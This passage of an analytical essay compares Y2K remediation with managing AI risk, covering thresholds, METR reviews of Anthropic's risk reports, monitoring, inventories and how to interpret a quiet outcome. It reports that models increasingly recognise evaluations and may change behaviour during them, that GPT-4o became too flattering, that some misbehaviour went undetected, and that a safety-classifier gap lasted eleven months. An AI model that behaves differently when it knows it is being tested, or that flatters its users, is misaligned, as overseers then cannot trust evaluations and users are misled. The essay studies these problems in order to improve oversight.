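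Loeb also thinks people met the challenge of Y2K, but is more interested in why they faced it. Businesses and governments had come to depend on computers that most people never saw. Loeb worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about companies building it into banking, telecommunications and the oil and gas industry, so that even people who refuse to use AI come to rely on it. Loeb also asks which of today's harmless-looking technical standards could cause trouble in 30 years. The failures at O2 and in New York's wireless network support this concern, since the people affected didn't know they depended on a certificate or a week counter, but these cases don't show how likely such failures are with AI.

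Other writers treat Y2K mainly as a warning against alarm. Kenneth Smith (2026), in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, wants the United States to modernize, but safely. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the Y2K bug was real but says that fear of it set off a spending frenzy, and that companies now profit from fear of AI in the same way.

In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, Strom (2026) suggests that somebody planned the current panic about AI, but admits there is no direct proof. Yet on the same day, in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026) listed control of information, cyberattacks and economic harm as real dangers. A person can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and that parts of it need attention, as Quiggin did about Y2K.

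In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, a newspaper column from late 2023, Noonan argues that computers did their real damage after 2000, by dividing people and addicting children, and that few people tried to stop it, partly because 2000 had "turned out all right". The title implies that Y2K was not a real danger, but Noonan accepts that the repairs may have prevented a crisis. To argue that AI is dangerous, Noonan relies on warnings from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the diplomat Henry Kissinger, and on distrust of the people who run AI companies. Y2K doesn't support that argument, because a date fault in old software is not evidence of what an AI model will do.

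Y2K can still help to show what makes a problem possible to repair in advance.

### Which features of Y2K does AI share?

The LessWrong post gives three reasons why Y2K was easier to deal with than Covid. There was no adversary, the work had a definite end, and anyone could test a system by changing its date. At least four other features also helped:

| Feature | Y2K | Security flaws in ordinary software | Faults in AI models |
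|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed deadline | Yes | No, attackers can strike at any time | No |
| A known fault | Yes | Yes, once someone finds it | Partly |
| A known repair | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| A cheap test of the future | Yes | Partly | No |
| No adversary | Yes | No | Not always |
| A repair that lasts | Mostly | Until the next flaw | Until the next model |
| Owners can repair their own systems | Often | Often, with the supplier's patch | Rarely |

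AI companies have no date to work towards, so they set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise further precautions. A threshold can replace a deadline only if the company can tell when its models have reached it. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined how the company had applied it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

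This kind of judgement is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for cybersecurity specialists, Anthropic's best tests of this kind have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them.

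Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to affect the world gradually, because organisations need time to turn new methods into products and then to adopt them. If they are right, people will have more time to adapt than a sudden jump would allow, but they will still have no day on which everyone can check whether the work is finished.

The faults in AI models are also only partly known, whereas programmers could describe the Y2K fault in a sentence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has to address known and unknown misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions) separately. The company considers severe, unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour very unlikely. But when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

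OpenAI fixed the flattering version of GPT-4o by restoring the previous one. This works only if the previous version behaves well and users can manage without whatever the new one added. Developers can also retrain a model, but Anthropic says that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A method that corrected one model might therefore fail on its successor. In contrast, a Y2K programmer who had learned to widen a date field could use the same method on the next program.

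### Testing a model that recognises the test

The clock test was probably the greatest advantage in preparing for Y2K. Chrysler's managers could change their plant's clocks and see what happened instead of trusting a forecast, because the plant's computers could not detect that the date was false.

AI models often do recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses results from automated audits in which Anthropic looked for signs of this inside its models. A judge gave each conversation a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice it made. The share of conversations with such scores has risen:

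| Model | Conversations scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These scores don't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved well in 43% of conversations only because it knew about the test. Knowing could have had little effect, or even made its behaviour worse. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect in either direction, so nobody can correct the audit results for it.

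In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could judge the company's methods better than its models.

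A simple calculation with invented figures shows why this doubt matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious fault, and that a sound system always passes its test. If the test misses the fault only 5% of the time, as a clock test might, the chance that a system that passes still has the fault is

(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%.

If the test misses the fault 60% of the time, the chance is

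(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 13%.

Passing the first test nearly rules out a fault, while passing the second lowers the risk only from 20% to 13%. Without knowing how often a test misses a fault, we can't tell how much a pass lowers the risk.

Testers can easily tell a model that the year is 2038, but this would reveal only faults triggered by the stated date. It would not show how the model will behave when a company gives it new tools, more responsibility or a kind of problem that doesn't exist yet.

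### Why the repairs never end

The LessWrong post points out that a bank could send its Y2K consultants home without a new variant of the bug appearing, whereas Covid produced the Delta variant. Attackers, however, do look for new variants. In *The Last Hurdle*, fatherlinux (2026), who works with customers of the Linux company Red Hat, repeats an estimate that one person with $5,000 to $10,000 could run a freely available model day and night to find undisclosed flaws.

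Repairs also go out of date faster. *Why Johnny Can't Patch* (Farquhar, 2026) describes a widely publicised flaw in PHP in late October 2026, followed in November by flaws in Nginx, Ruby, Java and then PHP again. A company that had finished patching PHP in October had to start again within weeks. Developers of AI models have a similar problem, because each new model needs its own tests.

A reader of the LessWrong post commented that organisations could budget for Y2K because they had about three years to fix it and each system took only a few days or weeks. Another reader doubted that each system took so little time, since Thomas's firm Deloitte had to hire an aircraft hangar for the consultants who worked on General Motors in Europe. But General Motors no longer needed those consultants once they had finished. A company that uses AI needs permanent staff for this work, so its security maintenance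 budget is a better comparison than its Y2K budget.

Who can make the repair depends on the kind of system. A company that pays for access to ChatGPT or Claude can't correct the model. The developer can replace it for everyone without users installing anything, which is easier in that respect than Y2K, but users can't hurry the developer or check the repair themselves. Companies that run a freely available model on their own computers can change it if their staff know how.

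Owners of ordinary software usually get a patch from the supplier but still have to install it. Alspach (2026) reports in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that many companies take weeks or months to do so. After 25 to 30 conversations with customers, fatherlinux concluded that getting finished repairs onto every machine is the last hurdle and the one that gets the least attention. Y2K is most useful as a model here because much of its cost also went into finding every affected system and making sure the repaired ones still worked together.

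### Lists, warnings and outside checks

Most Y2K projects began with an inventory. An inventory for AI would have to list which of an organisation's products use a model, which model and version each uses, what the model decides, and who can switch it off. Suppliers would also have to tell their customers whenever they changed the model. If the inventory left out the model's name, two products could look independent but share all their faults, as the payment terminals at five New Zealand petrol companies did.

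Some laws already require part of this. A 2020 executive order told US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and since January 2025 the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Keeping such lists accurate costs money. Air Force staff told the National Academies that what they had learned about their own systems could go out of date very quickly unless somebody paid to maintain it. They also worried that an enemy could use the inventory to choose targets, so an organisation should restrict access to a full list of its AI systems.

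Owners of the same model could also warn one another about its faults. The disclosure act of 1998 gave companies some protection from lawsuits over such warnings, but AI developers seem more worried about their competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, and protection from lawsuits would not have changed that.

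It may work better for an outside group to examine several companies in confidence and publish the faults they have in common. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step in this direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally. Apart from some exceptions noted in the report, none of the companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

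Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but other companies that use the same model may not be informed. State laws may not last. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would have overridden a good deal of state law.

With Y2K, auditors could refuse to approve a company's accounts, and Visa could fine banks up to £10,000 a month. The nearest equivalent at an AI company began on 15 October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its systems as its own risk team. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026). It could have vetoed the October review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing.

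Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. This lack of independent authority is the clearest difference from Y2K. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop it from releasing a model, so its criticism matters only if customers, investors or governments act on it. METR's review is still an improvement, since a reviewer who sees internal data can find faults that a reader of the company's report would miss.

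Insurers could add some pressure by refusing to cover companies that had not had an outside review. But to set a fair price, they would need to know how often AI failures cause losses and how many customers one fault could affect at once, and there is little experience from which to estimate either.

### Working without the model, and watching it

At Air Force bases, the Y2K contingency plan was usually to go back to pen and paper. One officer told the National Academies that each squadron and group had its own plan but the base as a whole had none. A company could easily have the same problem with AI if every department planned to borrow the same few experienced people.

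Returning to manual work requires enough people who can still do it. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a day, of which its AI system handles 900 and staff handle 100. If the system stops for five days, 4,500 claims will pile up. The office could hire more staff in advance, but it would be cheaper to decide which 100 claims a day are urgent and practise finding them.

*Pandemic-preparedness analogy for AI governance* (Neely, 2026) suggests asking what happens in the first 48 hours of an AI incident, who already has permission to act, and when anyone last tested the plan. Probably few organisations could answer all three. Banks in the European Union should be able to, since the act that requires the register of suppliers also makes them test their continuity plans every year.

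A staffed watch is harder to arrange for AI than it was for Y2K, when everyone knew which night to watch. The obvious time is after each new model or update. The watch also has to last longer than a night, because OpenAI took about two days to recognise that GPT-4o had become too flattering, and Microsoft's faulty e-mail change did no visible harm for three months.

Watching for crashes is not enough either. The Sheffield screening laboratory missed about 158 high-risk results in 20 weeks, or roughly eight a week. If it normally reported ten a week, the fault would have cut that to two, and a count that low would occur by chance in about one week in 360. A weekly count would probably have revealed the fault in January. A company that uses AI to sort job applications or insurance claims could track weekly acceptances in the same way.

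AI developers already do some of this. Anthropic describes reviewing each model before its own staff begin to use it, and monitoring it automatically afterwards. But examples in the unpublished version of the report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Deciding in advance what would count as success

Nobody designed a proper evaluation of Y2K before the rollover. The National Academies found that Air Force staff had little basis for deciding when they had done enough, so they kept looking for more to check until the last moment.

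An AI developer could plan better by writing down, before adding a safeguard, how often it expects a certain fault with and without it. It could then leave the safeguard out of a random share of uses where a failure would do little harm, and compare the results. If the fault appeared in 20 of 1,000 uses without the safeguard and 2 of 1,000 with it, the safeguard would clearly be working. If the fault appeared in neither group, the developer would learn that it was rare in those uses, but almost nothing about the safeguard. Developers should not use this method for faults that could do catastrophic harm, because it leaves some uses unprotected.

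Anthropic's risk reports do part of this by stating the company's claims and their limitations before anyone knows the outcome. But the company can change its thresholds, and it updated the one for automated AI research after the previous report. The change may have been justified, but the company should keep publishing results against the old threshold too. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the models became safer or the standard became easier to meet.

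### How to read a quiet outcome

Suppose that before an event, people think there is a 50% chance that the danger is serious, and separately a 50% chance that the repairs are good. If the danger isn't serious, nothing will go wrong. If it is serious, good repairs give a 90% chance of a quiet outcome and poor repairs a 20% chance. The figures are invented, but they show how much people can learn when nothing happens:

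| Possibility | Before | After a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was not serious | 50% | 65% |
| The danger was serious and the repairs were good | 25% | 29% |
| The danger was serious and the repairs were poor | 25% | 6% |

Sceptics can rightly say that a false alarm now looks more likely, and engineers can say the same about good repairs, whose overall chance has risen from 50% to 61%. Neither side has proved its case, because a quiet outcome mostly rules out the combination of a serious danger and poor repairs.

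We learn much more from places where nobody made good repairs. A quiet outcome would reduce the chance that the danger was serious from 50% to 17% if the repairs were known to be poor, but only to 47% if they were known to be good. This is why Italy, Russia and America's small businesses became so important in the dispute over Y2K.

Both sides of the argument about AI can misuse Y2K by ignoring the repairs made beforehand. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, doesn't mention Y2K but uses the same reasoning as people who call Y2K a false alarm. It describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as a 1964 prediction of an age of famine. Anyone can make such a list by choosing predictions that failed. The list also leaves out what people did in response. After 1964, for example, farmers greatly increased their harvests.

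People who warn about AI can make the opposite mistake and credit their warnings for each year without a disaster. If they would also treat a disaster as proof that they were right, no outcome could count against them. Both sides could avoid these mistakes by saying beforehand what they expect to happen to systems that nobody protects.

How people interpret a quiet outcome also affects what they pay for next. Neely argues that preparation gets too little money because it "has no visible deliverable" and nobody gets promoted for preventing a crisis. But Quiggin found that managers overspent on Y2K because they feared blame. The deadline may explain the difference. Everyone knew when Y2K failures would appear and who would have to explain them, while a manager who neglects AI safeguards may have changed jobs before anything goes wrong.

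A quiet period with AI can also mean that the danger has not arrived yet. Once a computer had handled every kind of date in 2000 correctly, its owner could stop worrying about Y2K. But if today's models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, as Jurkovic and colleagues believe, a quiet 2026 is weak evidence that more capable models will be safe.

A period without incidents is still some evidence of safety. In March 2026 METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence against faults that appear often and do obvious harm, but it is weak evidence against faults with rare triggers and doesn't show that every safeguard is working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen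 conversations for dangerous requests. The gap affected protection against known chemical and biological weapons and had lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it.
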